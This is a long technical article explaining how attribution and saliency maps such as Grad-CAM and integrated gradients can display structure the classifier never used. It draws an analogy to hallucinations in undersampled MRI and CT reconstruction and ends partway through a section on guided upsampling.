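# When attribution maps show structure the model never used

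## How can an attribution map show something the model did not use?

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, is an array that scores each part of an input by its importance to a model's output. For images, it is usually a heatmap over the photograph, with warm colours on the parts that mattered most. Developers use these maps to debug models. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests that doctors could also use them to see which part of a scan led a model to its recommendation.

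Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe a model that recognises cars. If cars and highways mostly appear together in the training photographs, the model can rely on either the body of the car or the highway in the background. Both cues work well on similar photographs, so accuracy figures alone can't show which one the model uses, but the highway cue fails once the setting changes. An attribution map that highlights the road would be a useful warning.

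Some of the edges and shapes in an attribution map come from the photograph or from the software that drew the map, not from the model's computation. We call this detail added structure. Understanding how it gets into the map requires knowing roughly what the model computes and how a map is made from that computation.

### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier assigns an image a label from a fixed list. Its input is an array of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in total. For every label, the classifier computes a class score, a single number that rises with the evidence for that label. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Attribution methods mostly work on the score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* because a class's probability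 can rise without any change in its own score if the scores of other classes fall.

The convolutional layers sit between the pixels and the scores. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, such as 3 by 3, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds the products. These sums form a feature map, a new grid that shows where one pattern occurs and how strongly. Each layer has many grids of weights, so it produces a stack of feature maps. A ReLU usually follows and replaces every negative number with zero.

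In ResNet-50, a common 50-layer classifier, the grids shrink from 112 by 112 near the start to 7 by 7 at the end, as *Assessing the Impact of Image Super Resolution on White Blood Cell Classification* (2025) describes. The network then averages each of the 2,048 final grids to a single number, as *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025) also describes. A last layer of weights combines these averages into class scores.

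One more idea is necessary. The gradient of a class score is a list with one number per input value, and each number gives the rate at which the score would change if that value rose very slightly and all the others stayed put. Software computes it with a backward pass, which starts at the score and works back through the layers. At a ReLU, the gradient passes where the ReLU's input was positive and stops where it wasn't. (Guided backpropagation, a modified backward pass, discards negative gradients there too.)

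### Four ways to compute a map

The plain gradient map is the oldest of the four. Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network isn't linear. Close to one particular image, though, a linear function approximates it, and the gradient supplies the weights. Write $S_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$ on image $x$, and $x_i$ for one input value. The map is then

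$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

with the largest of the three colour values standing for each pixel.

Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the value it belongs to:

$$M_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input went to zero.

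Both methods inspect the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of the image, which can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Between $x=0$ and $x=1$ the output climbs from 0 to 1, and after that it is flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives the only input there is no importance at all. Their remedy, integrated gradients, picks a baseline $x'$ to stand for "nothing there", often a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

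$$M_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the line are enough. In the example, the method now returns 1, the full change in the output. The values always sum to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, a property called completeness.

The user chooses the baseline, and that choice can change the attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Each input gets half the credit with a baseline of (0, 0), but the second gets all of it if the baseline is (1, 0). Neither result is an error, because each compares the input with a different baseline.

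Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient of the class score with respect to the feature maps of a late layer, usually the last convolutional one. They average that gradient over each feature map to get one weight per map, and then add the weighted maps together:

$$M_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

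Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The resulting map is coarse because it has the same resolution as the layer it came from, which is 14 by 14 for VGG, an older classifier, and 7 by 7 for ResNet-50.

### One photograph, from pixels to overlay

Suppose we make a Grad-CAM map for the class "dog" using ResNet-50 and a photograph of a dog on a sofa. Before the model runs, separate code crops and resizes the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, discarding anything outside the crop. The model itself then computes 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells in its forward pass.

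Next the user picks a class and a layer. Choosing "sofa" instead would give a different map from the same forward pass. The method can use any convolutional layer, and an earlier one would give a finer grid.

Grad-CAM can also put colour in the wrong place because it averages gradients, a problem Draelos and Carin (2020) identified in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Suppose a network has one feature map with two cells, both holding the value 1, and its final layer gives the first cell a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 0. The score is 2, all of it from the first cell. The gradients are 2 and 0, and their average is 1, so Grad-CAM assigns 1 to both cells. Half of the map's colour is then on the second cell, which contributed nothing to the score. HiResCAM instead multiplies each cell by its own gradient before any summing,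 and returns 2 and 0.

ResNet-50 avoids this problem because it averages every feature map before the last layer of weights. All 49 cells of a feature map therefore have the same gradient, and averaging the gradients loses nothing. Draelos and Carin prove that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree for networks of this design. Before the ReLU, the 49 cells of the coarse map also add up exactly to the class score, apart from a constant the last layer adds, so the map at this stage describes the network's final step about as well as any map could.

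The next two steps make the map differ from what the model computed. The ReLU removes every cell that counted against "dog", because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only positive evidence. Rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 then gives the strongest cell full colour, whether its score was large or tiny.

Upsampling then enlarges the grid from 49 values to 50,176, so each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, computes each new value as a weighted average of the nearest cells, which produces the smooth, round blobs common in published heatmaps. Some tools also use a guide image, normally the photograph itself, to pull the borders of the blobs towards nearby edges.

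A colour scale turns the attribution values into a picture, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found the choice of scale "surprisingly nuanced". In gradient maps, a few pixels often have values far above the rest, and unless the software caps them (at the 99th percentile, say), the map may look almost entirely black. Dropping the signs also has a large effect, because evidence for and evidence against then get the same colour. In their reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state whether they clipped, smoothed, thresholded or recoloured a map before showing it.

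Finally, the software overlays the half-transparent colours on the photograph, and the dog's ear appears in crisp red. The ear's sharp outline comes from the photograph, since the red comes from just one or two cells of the coarse map.

### Three sources of structure

Everything visible in the overlay comes from the model's weights, the input image or the drawing method, which here includes the rule for computing the map, the upsampling and the colours.

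The image affects the attribution map in two ways. It affects the map through the model's feature maps, as it should, because an attribution map that ignored the photograph would be useless. It can also add structure to the map without passing through the model. This happens when the map is overlaid on the photograph, when the photograph is used as a guide image, and when gradient times input multiplies by $x_i$ in its formula. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a black-and-white edge in the input can put an edge-like structure in the final picture even if the underlying map has no edges.

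An extreme example is a model that only adds up an image's pixel values. Shuffling the pixels into noise would not change its score, so the model uses none of the image's structure. The plain gradient is 1 at every pixel, and its map is correctly a uniform grey. Gradient times input, however, returns the pixel values themselves, so the map for a photograph of a dog shows the dog. Integrated gradients with a black baseline produces the same map, and completeness holds exactly.

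The multiplication is defensible in a linear model because, as Smilkov and colleagues also note, $x_i w_i$ is the contribution of pixel $i$ to the score. In the brightness example, every number in the map is correct as a contribution. The mistake happens when a person sees a dog in the map and concludes that the model found one. The multiplication can also hide something the model did recognise. If black is encoded as zero, the pixels of a black ball on a white background always get zero attribution, however well the model recognises the ball.

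Structure from the photograph itself can enter an integrated gradients map in two ways. The formula multiplies the averaged gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues then used the result to scale the pixels of the actual image in their object-recognition pictures.

A single attribution map can't show which source its structure came from. If the colour falls in an odd place, the model may have relied on something odd, or the method may have misplaced the colour. Sundararajan and colleagues found that the empirical evaluations they considered could not tell these cases apart. The better approach is to change one source and hold the others fixed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) do this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* with randomisation tests, which scramble the weights or the training labels. They also use an edge detector for comparison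 because it draws outlines without a model.

### Seeing a region, responding to it, using its shape

Readers of a heatmap tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

"The model could see this region" means that a path in the network leads from those pixels to the output. In most classifiers this is true of nearly the whole image, so it is very little evidence that the model used the region.

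"The output responded to this region" means that the score would change if the region's content changed. Attribution maps are meant to measure this, but a gradient covers only tiny changes, and in the toy network described earlier, Grad-CAM marked a cell that had no effect on the score.

"The model used this shape" is a much stronger claim. It means that the score depends on how the pixels are arranged, so changing the outline of the ear, for example, would lower the score even if the colour and brightness of the area stayed the same. The brightness model never uses a shape in this sense, even though the first two claims are true of every pixel.

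A red ear in a Grad-CAM overlay supports at most the second claim, and only for the general area of the ear, but it is easily misread as support for the third. Draelos and Carin prove that their method highlights only what the model used, but even that proof applies to locations in a feature map, not outlines.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an interpretation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model", and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An attribution map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computed. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an interpretation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

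Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system to show that an explanation can be convincing without being faithful to the model. It highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. When the answer is correct, it highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. People using it would make better decisions, since sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached its answers. So neither a user study showing that a map is helpful nor an expert's opinion that it looks right is evidence that the map is faithful. Their worst case is a judge who trusts a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

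Even so, image researchers have often judged maps by eye. Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that a good visual explanation should single out the predicted class and be high-resolution. Smilkov and colleagues, who had no correct answers to compare with, looked for "visual coherence", which they illustrate with highlights that fall on the object rather than the background. For the car classifier that relies on the highway, a faithful map would highlight the road, so it would look less coherent than an unfaithful map that neatly outlined the car. Added structure causes a similar problem, because sharp edges in the right places make a map more convincing without adding information about the model.

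Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will be strictly faithful, because an interpretation approximates the model's process and so must lose some of it. They prefer to ask whether an interpretation is faithful enough for a given use. For maps, the answer can depend on scale. The Grad-CAM map of the dog may be a good guide to which of 49 blocks raised the score but provide no evidence about the outline of an ear.

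## How much fine detail can a coarse map support?

Enlarging a coarse map of 49 cells into an overlay of 50,176 pixels fills in values that Grad-CAM never computed. Medical imaging researchers have studied a version of this problem for years, because scanners often record fewer values than the finished image contains. They use the term "hallucination" for false structure that comes from the reconstruction method's prior assumptions rather than the measurements.

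Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is the usual example. A full set of measurements would take several hours, according to *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026), so hospitals take only some of them and software estimates the rest. The paper reproduces one reconstruction that added a sulcus, a groove in the surface of the brain, that the original did not contain, and another that removed the evidence of a torn meniscus from a knee scan. Haller et al. (2025), in *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, warn radiologists that lesions can appear or disappear at very high acceleration rates.

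### What the measurements leave open

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, start from the standard model of a linear scanner:

$$y = Hf + n$$

Here $f$ is the list of pixel values of the true object, $y$ is the list of measurements and $n$ is noise. The matrix $H$ describes how the scanner turns an object into measurements. If there are fewer measurements than pixels, some patterns $z$ satisfy $Hz = 0$. These patterns form the null space of $H$. Adding one to the object does not change the measurements, because $H(f+z) = Hf$, so no analysis of $y$ alone can reveal whether the pattern is there.

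Every object splits in exactly one way into a part that the measurements determine and a part in the null space:

$$f = f_{\text{meas}} + f_{\text{null}}, \qquad f_{\text{meas}} = H^{+}Hf, \qquad f_{\text{null}} = (I - H^{+}H)f$$

The matrix $H^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $H$. It recovers the measurable part and puts nothing in the null space.

Some patterns reach the measurements so weakly that recovering them means dividing by a number close to zero, which magnifies the noise. Bhadra and colleagues therefore rank the patterns by their singular values, which measure how strongly each one registers, and use only the strongest to form the truncated pseudoinverse, $H_P^{+}$. They count the weak patterns as part of the null space too, and from here on $f_{\text{meas}}$ and $f_{\text{null}}$ refer to this adjusted split.

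Anything a reconstruction shows in the null space has to come from a prior, an assumption about what objects look like. The prior can be a simple rule, such as a preference for smooth areas with few edges, or something a neural network learned from thousands of earlier scans.

### Two hallucination maps

Write $\hat f$ for a finished reconstruction. Bhadra and colleagues define one hallucination map for each part of the split. In the measurable part, they compare the reconstruction with what the truncated pseudoinverse recovers from the data:

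$$\hat f^{\,HM}_{\text{meas}} = \hat f_{\text{meas}} - H_P^{+}y$$

This needs no knowledge of the true object. The null-space map does:

$$\hat f^{\,HM}_{\text{null}} = \mathbb{1}(\hat f_{\text{null}}) \odot (\hat f_{\text{null}} - f_{\text{null}})$$

The mask $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at every pixel where the reconstruction's null-space part is non-zero and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. So the map records the error in the null-space part only at pixels where the method filled something in.

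The truncated pseudoinverse scores zero on both maps. Its measurable part is $H_P^{+}y$, so the first difference is zero. Its null-space part is zero everywhere, so the switch is off at every pixel. Without the switch, the second map would equal $-f_{\text{null}}$, which is everything the method left out. The second map's zero is therefore partly a matter of definition, because Bhadra and colleagues added the switch to ensure that a method with no prior would have no hallucinations. They also point out that such an image can still contain artefacts, because it omits $f_{\text{null}}$.

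They tested the definitions on simulated MRI. From brain images of 320 by 320 pixels, they computed the measurements of an idealised scanner, kept about a third of them, and added noise and a phase error that imitates a faulty model of the scanner. They then reconstructed the images with three methods. The first, a U-Net, is a neural network trained on 2,500 adult brain images. The second, PLS-TV, uses no training data and is biased towards images with few changes in brightness. The third, the deep image prior (DIP), restricts the result to images that an untrained network can produce. The test set had 69 adult images and 69 images from a study of children with epilepsy, which came from different scanners.

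To find regions with coherent false structure, they smoothed each null-space map, kept the top 5% of values and dropped any patch smaller than 100 pixels. Inside these regions they compared the reconstruction with the true image using SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. The medians were:

| Method | Adult images | Children's images |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| PLS-TV | 0.71 | 0.73 |
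| DIP | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The learned prior helped a great deal on images like those it was learned from, but its advantage disappeared on the children's scans. In one of those scans, the U-Net produced distinct false structures that the other two methods did not. The simulation was small, and Bhadra and colleagues chose the smoothing by rule of thumb, so the exact figures matter less than the loss of the advantage.

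One false structure appeared in the output of all three methods. It came from the phase error, so it was a mistake but not a hallucination. Attribution maps need the same distinction. In the two-cell network described earlier, Grad-CAM coloured a cell that contributed nothing because it averages gradients, and more careful upsampling would not have fixed this.

### How researchers measure hallucination now

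Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025) note in *CHEM* that there is still no consensus on a common framework. Their measure splits an image into small directional textures, compares each with the true image, and averages how far the errors exceed a calibrated margin. Bhadra's maps are hard to use outside simulations. According to Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, developers often lack the scanner's matrix $H$, and computing its singular values can take more memory than they have.

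Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration compare a restored image with a reference image patch by patch, measuring how well the two agree at each level of detail, from broad shapes to fine edges. Agreement normally falls as the detail gets finer. If it drops below a set level while the detail is still too coarse, the method flags the patch as a likely hallucination. Examples marked by experts, or one of Bhadra's maps, determine what counts as too coarse.

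Kc and colleagues ran their main test on computed tomography (CT) scans, which they shrank by a factor of four before training a network on six patients to restore the lost resolution. One restored image shows two loops of bowel where the patient had one, and the error is hard to notice without the original next to it. Across 188 test images, or 12,032 patches, the method flagged 3.7% of patches when the images had the same smooth finish as the training scans and 6.5% when the same scans were sharper. A more advanced network scored better on the usual whole-image measures, PSNR and SSIM, but had slightly more flagged patches (4.2% and 7.5%). Kc and colleagues say some of the increase could be false alarms. The test set contained only one patient, who also supplied the five images used to set the threshold, so the rates may not carry over to other people.

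They also reused Bhadra's MRI data and trained U-Net, and the definitions give different results in this case. The table gives the share of 196 patches that their method flagged.

| Reconstruction | Share of data kept | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse Fourier transform | All | 1.0% |
| Inverse Fourier transform | Half | 11.2% |
| Inverse Fourier transform | A third | 30.6% |
| U-Net | A third | 21.9% |
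| PLS-TV | A third | 21.4% |

In this set-up, the inverse Fourier transform with zeros in place of the missing data is the pseudoinverse. By Bhadra's definition, its output contains no hallucinations, while Kc's method finds more in it than in the output of any of the alternatives. The results differ partly because Kc and colleagues count the removal of a true structure as a hallucination, and partly because, as they warn, their method also flags ordinary artefacts. Both results matter for someone reading an attribution map. A method that adds nothing can't mislead by inventing detail, but the absence of detail in its output is no evidence that the object lacked it.

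Super-resolution, which enlarges ordinary photographs, has a similar split. Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, showed 200 people 540 enlarged images from six generative methods, each alongside the true image, and asked them to rate hallucination while ignoring differences in sharpness alone. The standard scores, PSNR and SSIM, were close to useless for predicting these ratings, with rank correlations of only 0.16 and 0.01. The researchers' own measure reached 0.62. It has a vision-language model write questions and answers about each image in a pair, then checks whether the same answers remain likely when the model is given the other image. A prompt from Ren, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Score*, which just asks for a rating from 1 to 5, reached 0.54 with the same model.

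Ryou and colleagues also scored bicubic interpolation, a decades-old formula that enlarges a picture smoothly. On both of their test sets, it hallucinated less than all six generative methods, though its output was blurry and scored very badly on visual quality. Only a method they had tuned against their own measure beat it. But in Kc's CT test, bicubic interpolation was by far the worst, with 37% of patches flagged on the smooth images. The result again depends on how heavily a measure penalises lost detail.

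None of these problems is obvious to a person looking at the image. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) quotes a clinical evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, an AI tool for accelerated MRI. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of the accelerated sequences, but 84.8% of them had new artefacts. Some artefacts looked like possible lesions, which other scans of the same patients ruled out.

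### A limit that applies to every method

Iagaru and colleagues prove that better networks can't fully remove these errors. The feasible set contains all the realistic objects that could have produced a given set of measurements, allowing for noise. Its diameter is the distance between the two members that differ most. A method that returns one answer must be at least half the diameter away from one of those two, and the measurements are consistent with either being the true object.

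Checking a reconstruction against the data doesn't help with this, because every member of the feasible set reproduces the measurements to within the noise when run back through $H$. *HalluGen* (2025) uses "extrinsic" for hallucinations of this sort, which fit the measurements but are wrong where the measurements carry no information.

In their simplest experiment, which is also the closest to a coarse map, Iagaru and colleagues blurred handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and averaged them down to 12 by 12. They trained networks to restore the originals, leaving the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data. The network trained without noise made no hallucinations on the first 100 test images, even though averaging had discarded most of the pixel values. No two originals in the collection had exactly the same small version, so each small image was compatible with only one known original.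 With noise in the training data this was no longer true, and hallucinations became more frequent as the noise increased. At the highest noise level, the network turned one 4 into a clean, convincing 9.

So a large null space doesn't guarantee a large error. If we know enough about what the object can look like, a few numbers may be enough to identify it. The larger the null space, the more we rely on the prior, and we then have to ask whether that reliance is justified.

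The researchers also tested individual details by copying a feature from one brain scan and pasting only its null-space part into another, which left the measurements almost unchanged. A pineal cyst still looked like a cyst after this step, but it disappeared when a U-Net reconstructed the altered scan from about an eighth of the data. A larger mass no longer looked like the original after pasting, because much of it registered in the measurements and was therefore left out.

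Satellite images gave the same kind of result. At a resolution of 10 metres, buildings in good and bad repair could produce nearly the same image, but removing a whole group of houses would noticeably change it. Coarse data alone can therefore support a claim that the houses are there, but not a claim about their condition.

Across more than 160,000 small satellite patches, Iagaru and colleagues found that a generative model's error tended to be at the theoretical minimum, which is half the diameter of the feasible set. The model achieved this by predicting an image near the middle of that set, which made the prediction blurry. In MRI, the errors were usually above the minimum but similar in size.

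### What 49 numbers leave open

The theorems above apply to attribution maps only by analogy, since none of them is about Grad-CAM. Suppose a true fine map existed, with one value for each of the 224 by 224 pixels, and each cell of a 7 by 7 coarse map held the average of its own block of 32 by 32 pixels. The coarse map would then be the measurement $y$, and $H$ would be the averaging.

With 50,176 unknown pixel values and 49 measurements, the null space has 50,127 dimensions, or 99.9% of the total. It contains every pattern that averages zero within each block. Each block has 1,024 pixels, and fixing their average leaves 1,023 dimensions free. A 14 by 14 map is only slightly better, with 49,980 free dimensions, or 99.6%.

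The pseudoinverse has a simple form here. Each row of $H$ has the value 1/1,024 at the pixels of one block and zero elsewhere, and the blocks don't overlap. It follows that $HH^{T} = \tfrac{1}{1024}I$, and therefore

$$H^{+} = H^{T}(HH^{T})^{-1} = 1024\,H^{T}$$

The entries of $H^{+}$ are all ones and zeros, so it copies each cell's value into all 1,024 of that cell's pixels. This produces the plain block map of 49 flat squares. All 49 singular values are equal, so there are no weak patterns to truncate. Under Bhadra's definitions, the block map has zero hallucination because it puts nothing in the null space.

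A cell of only four pixels is enough to show what the average hides. Suppose its value is 0.5. All of these fine maps fit:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

One map is flat, two have a horizontal edge, one has a vertical edge and one has a diagonal. Subtracting the flat map from any of the others leaves a pattern of +0.5s and −0.5s. This pattern averages to zero, so it is in the null space.

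The half-diameter rule holds here too. If fine values must lie between 0 and 1, the two maps with horizontal edges are as far apart as any two maps that fit, at a distance of 2 (the square root of the summed squared differences). Every possible answer is at least 1 away from one of them. The flat map is 1 away from both and at most 1 away from any other map that fits, so it has the smallest possible worst-case error. Either edge map could be exactly right, but it could also be off by 2.

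In the photograph of the dog, a fine map whose red area stops at the edge of the ear can have the same block averages as one whose red area stops at the edge of a cushion, or one with a round blob in the middle of the block. The coarse map gives no reason to prefer any of them. An upsampler that follows a guide image produces the outline of the ear because it is based on the assumption that attribution changes where the colours of the photograph change. Smooth interpolation is based on a different assumption. A refined map could therefore reproduce all 49 averages exactly even if all its edges came from the photograph.

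The digits experiment suggests that a good enough prior could make the choice correctly, but people know what handwritten digits look like, and there is no comparable collection of true fine maps to learn from. The assumption that a model's evidence follows the outlines of objects is also a claim about how the model works, which is usually what the map's reader wants to find out. It would be a bad assumption for the car classifier that relied on the highway.

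A coarse map supports larger patterns better than fine detail. If several neighbouring cells over the dog's head have high values and the cells over the sofa have low ones, that difference is present in the 49 values before any upsampling. Those values don't determine whether the colour stops at the ear or ten pixels beyond it.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Someone can check a reconstructed brain scan against a slower scan of the same brain and find that the extra sulcus was false. Attribution has no agreed true fine map to check against. For the model that only adds up pixel values, the gradient gives a uniform grey and gradient times input gives a picture of the dog, and both are correct answers to different questions. Without a true map, Bhadra's null-space map can't be computed for an attribution map, because the formula needs $f_{\text{null}}$. The measures of Kc and Ryou need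 a reference image, so they don't transfer directly either.

An edge that an upsampler copies from a photograph is added structure even if the model used that edge, because the map would have shown it whether or not the model did. This fault differs from hallucination in a scanner's image, since nobody would call a detail a hallucination if the scanner's software had guessed it correctly.

Li and colleagues mention an existing score for hallucination in attribution maps, which compares the number of edges that appear only in the map with the number in the input image. The score detects added edges that are absent from the photograph, but it misses the kind of structure that a guide image adds, because those edges are copied from the photograph and appear in both pictures.

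The averaging is the other weak point, because a Grad-CAM cell is a weighted sum of feature values at one position in a late layer, not an average of pixel attributions. Every convolution mixes a position with its neighbours, so after dozens of layers a cell's value can depend on pixels far outside its own 32 by 32 block. The straight borders in the block map are therefore also a drawing convention, though they show the real resolution clearly. The ReLU and the rescaling to a range from 0 to 1 are both nonlinear and discard more information.

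Part of this objection does not affect the count of 50,127, because any 49 linear measurements of 50,176 unknowns leave at least that many dimensions free, whether or not the measurements are averages. But the averaging does affect which patterns are invisible and whether the pseudoinverse is a block map.

An auditor with access to the model can usually run it again, whereas measurements that an MRI scanner skipped can't be taken once the patient has left. The limit on what one coarse map can support therefore doesn't stop the auditor from collecting more data, for example by redrawing the outline of the ear and checking whether the score for "dog" changes.

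## What do upsampling and image guidance add to a map?

A Grad-CAM map must be enlarged from 7 by 7 cells to 224 by 224 pixels to cover a photograph. Interpolating from the coarse values alone mostly adds blur, which readers can recognise as blur. When the photograph also guides the upsampling, it adds outlines, which are much easier to mistake for something the model detected.

### Interpolation ignores the photograph

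In bilinear interpolation, the usual default, a cell's weight falls linearly from 1 at its own centre to 0 at the centre of the next cell.

A row of three cells is enough to show the effect. Suppose the cells hold 0, 1 and 0, and each becomes four pixels. The pixels of the middle cell lie 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 pixels from its centre, and neighbouring centres are four pixels apart. The weights are therefore 1 − 1.5/4 = 0.625 and 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875, and the middle cell becomes

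$$0.625,\quad 0.875,\quad 0.875,\quad 0.625$$

Copying the value into all four pixels would have given a total of 4, but these values add up to 3. The missing quarter spreads into the two neighbouring cells, each of which now has pixels at 0.125 and 0.375 although its own value was 0. On a two-dimensional grid, this happens along both rows and columns, so an isolated hot cell keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of its total, and the other 44% spreads to surrounding cells whose value was 0.

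Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Attribution Upsampling should Redistribute, Not Interpolate* that any interpolation whose weights reach across a cell border changes a cell's total for at least one coarse map. Changing one cell's value also alters the colours in the neighbouring cell near their shared border.

Bicubic interpolation uses four cells in each direction instead of two, and some of its weights are negative. In photographs this makes edges look crisper. In an attribution map it causes ringing, which means false dips and bumps next to an abrupt change. With a standard version of the formula, the same row of 0, 1 and 0 becomes

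$$-0.07,\ -0.05,\ 0.09,\ 0.39\ \ |\ \ 0.73,\ 0.96,\ 0.96,\ 0.73\ \ |\ \ 0.39,\ 0.09,\ -0.05,\ -0.07$$

The coarse map had no negative values, but the enlarged one does. If the software then stretches the colour scale from the lowest value to the highest, the dips get the bottom colour and every true zero elsewhere gets a faint positive tint. Enlarging can also add a bright ridge that was not in the coarse map. In a longer row of 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, for example, the pixels just before the drop reach 1.07.

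Using ordinary photographs and the VGG classifier, Buono and colleagues measured the average error in a cell's total as 0.12 for bilinear interpolation and 0.87 for bicubic. Something in the set-up besides the formulas must contribute to that gap, since bicubic interpolation keeps 3.38 of the middle cell's 4 in the row above, while bilinear keeps only 3.

Leakage matters most when someone sums the values in a map, for example to report what share of the attribution falls inside a tumour's outline. It matters less when someone just looks at the map, because the blur is about one cell wide and the coarse map can only locate things to within roughly one cell.

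Buono and colleagues also show three test images, a square, a triangle and a circle, whose enlarged maps are identical even though different regions mattered in each. They attribute this to interpolation, but bilinear interpolation never turns two different coarse maps into the same enlarged map, so the three coarse maps must already have been identical. Telling the shapes apart therefore requires information from outside the coarse map, and the photograph is the most convenient source.

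### Joint bilateral upsampling

Joint bilateral upsampling is the classic way to use a guide image. It needs no training. Seo, Hamilton and Kim (2025), in *Upsample Anything*, give the formula, written here for a coarse attribution map $M$ and a guide image $I$:

$$\hat M(p) = \frac{\sum_q w_{pq}\,M(q)}{\sum_q w_{pq}}, \qquad w_{pq} = e^{-d_{pq}^2/2\sigma_s^2}\; e^{-c_{pq}^2/2\sigma_r^2}$$

Here $p$ is a pixel in the enlarged map and $q$ runs over the nearby cells. The distance between $p$ and $q$ is $d_{pq}$, and the difference between their colours in the guide $I$ is $c_{pq}$. A cell gets less weight the further it is from $p$ and the more its colour differs from the colour at $p$. The division makes the weights sum to one. $\sigma_s$ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance, and $\sigma_r$ controls how quickly they fall with colour difference. If $\sigma_r$ is small, each pixel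 gets its value almost entirely from cells of a matching colour.

Suppose two neighbouring cells hold 0.2 and 0.8. The first covers pixels 1 to 4 and the second covers pixels 5 to 8. The software reads the guide's colour at pixel 2 for the first cell and at pixel 6 for the second. In the guide, pixels 1 to 3 are dark (0) and the rest are bright (1).

Pixel 4 belongs to the first cell, so copying would give it 0.2. It is equally far from pixels 2 and 6, so distance alone would weight both cells equally. But pixel 4 is bright, like pixel 6. If $\sigma_r$ is 0.1, the weight of the dark cell is multiplied by $e^{-50}$, and pixel 4 gets 0.8. The step in the map now comes after pixel 3, at the edge in the guide. If we change the guide so that it turns bright after pixel 5, the step moves there too.

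| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied blocks | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bilinear | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.275 | 0.425 | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Guide edge after pixel 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Guide edge after pixel 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The model's two values, 0.2 and 0.8, are the same in every row. They determine the size of the step, and the guide determines where it falls. If the two cells held the same value, no edge in the guide could produce a step, and if the guide were a uniform grey, the map would change gradually from 0.2 to 0.8. A striped guide can produce a striped map, because every dark stripe between these two cells gets about 0.2 and every bright stripe gets about 0.8.

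The guide also changes how much attribution each cell has. With the edge after pixel 3, the average over the first cell rises from 0.2 to 0.35. So this kind of guidance can contradict the coarse map's values, as well as fill in detail that the coarse map does not determine (the null space of the previous section).

### The guided filter

The guided filter is a second classic method. It assumes that within any small window, the map is a straight-line function of the guide's brightness:

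$$\hat M(p) = a\,I(p) + b, \qquad a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(I, M)}{\mathrm{var}(I) + \varepsilon}, \qquad b = \bar M - a\bar I$$

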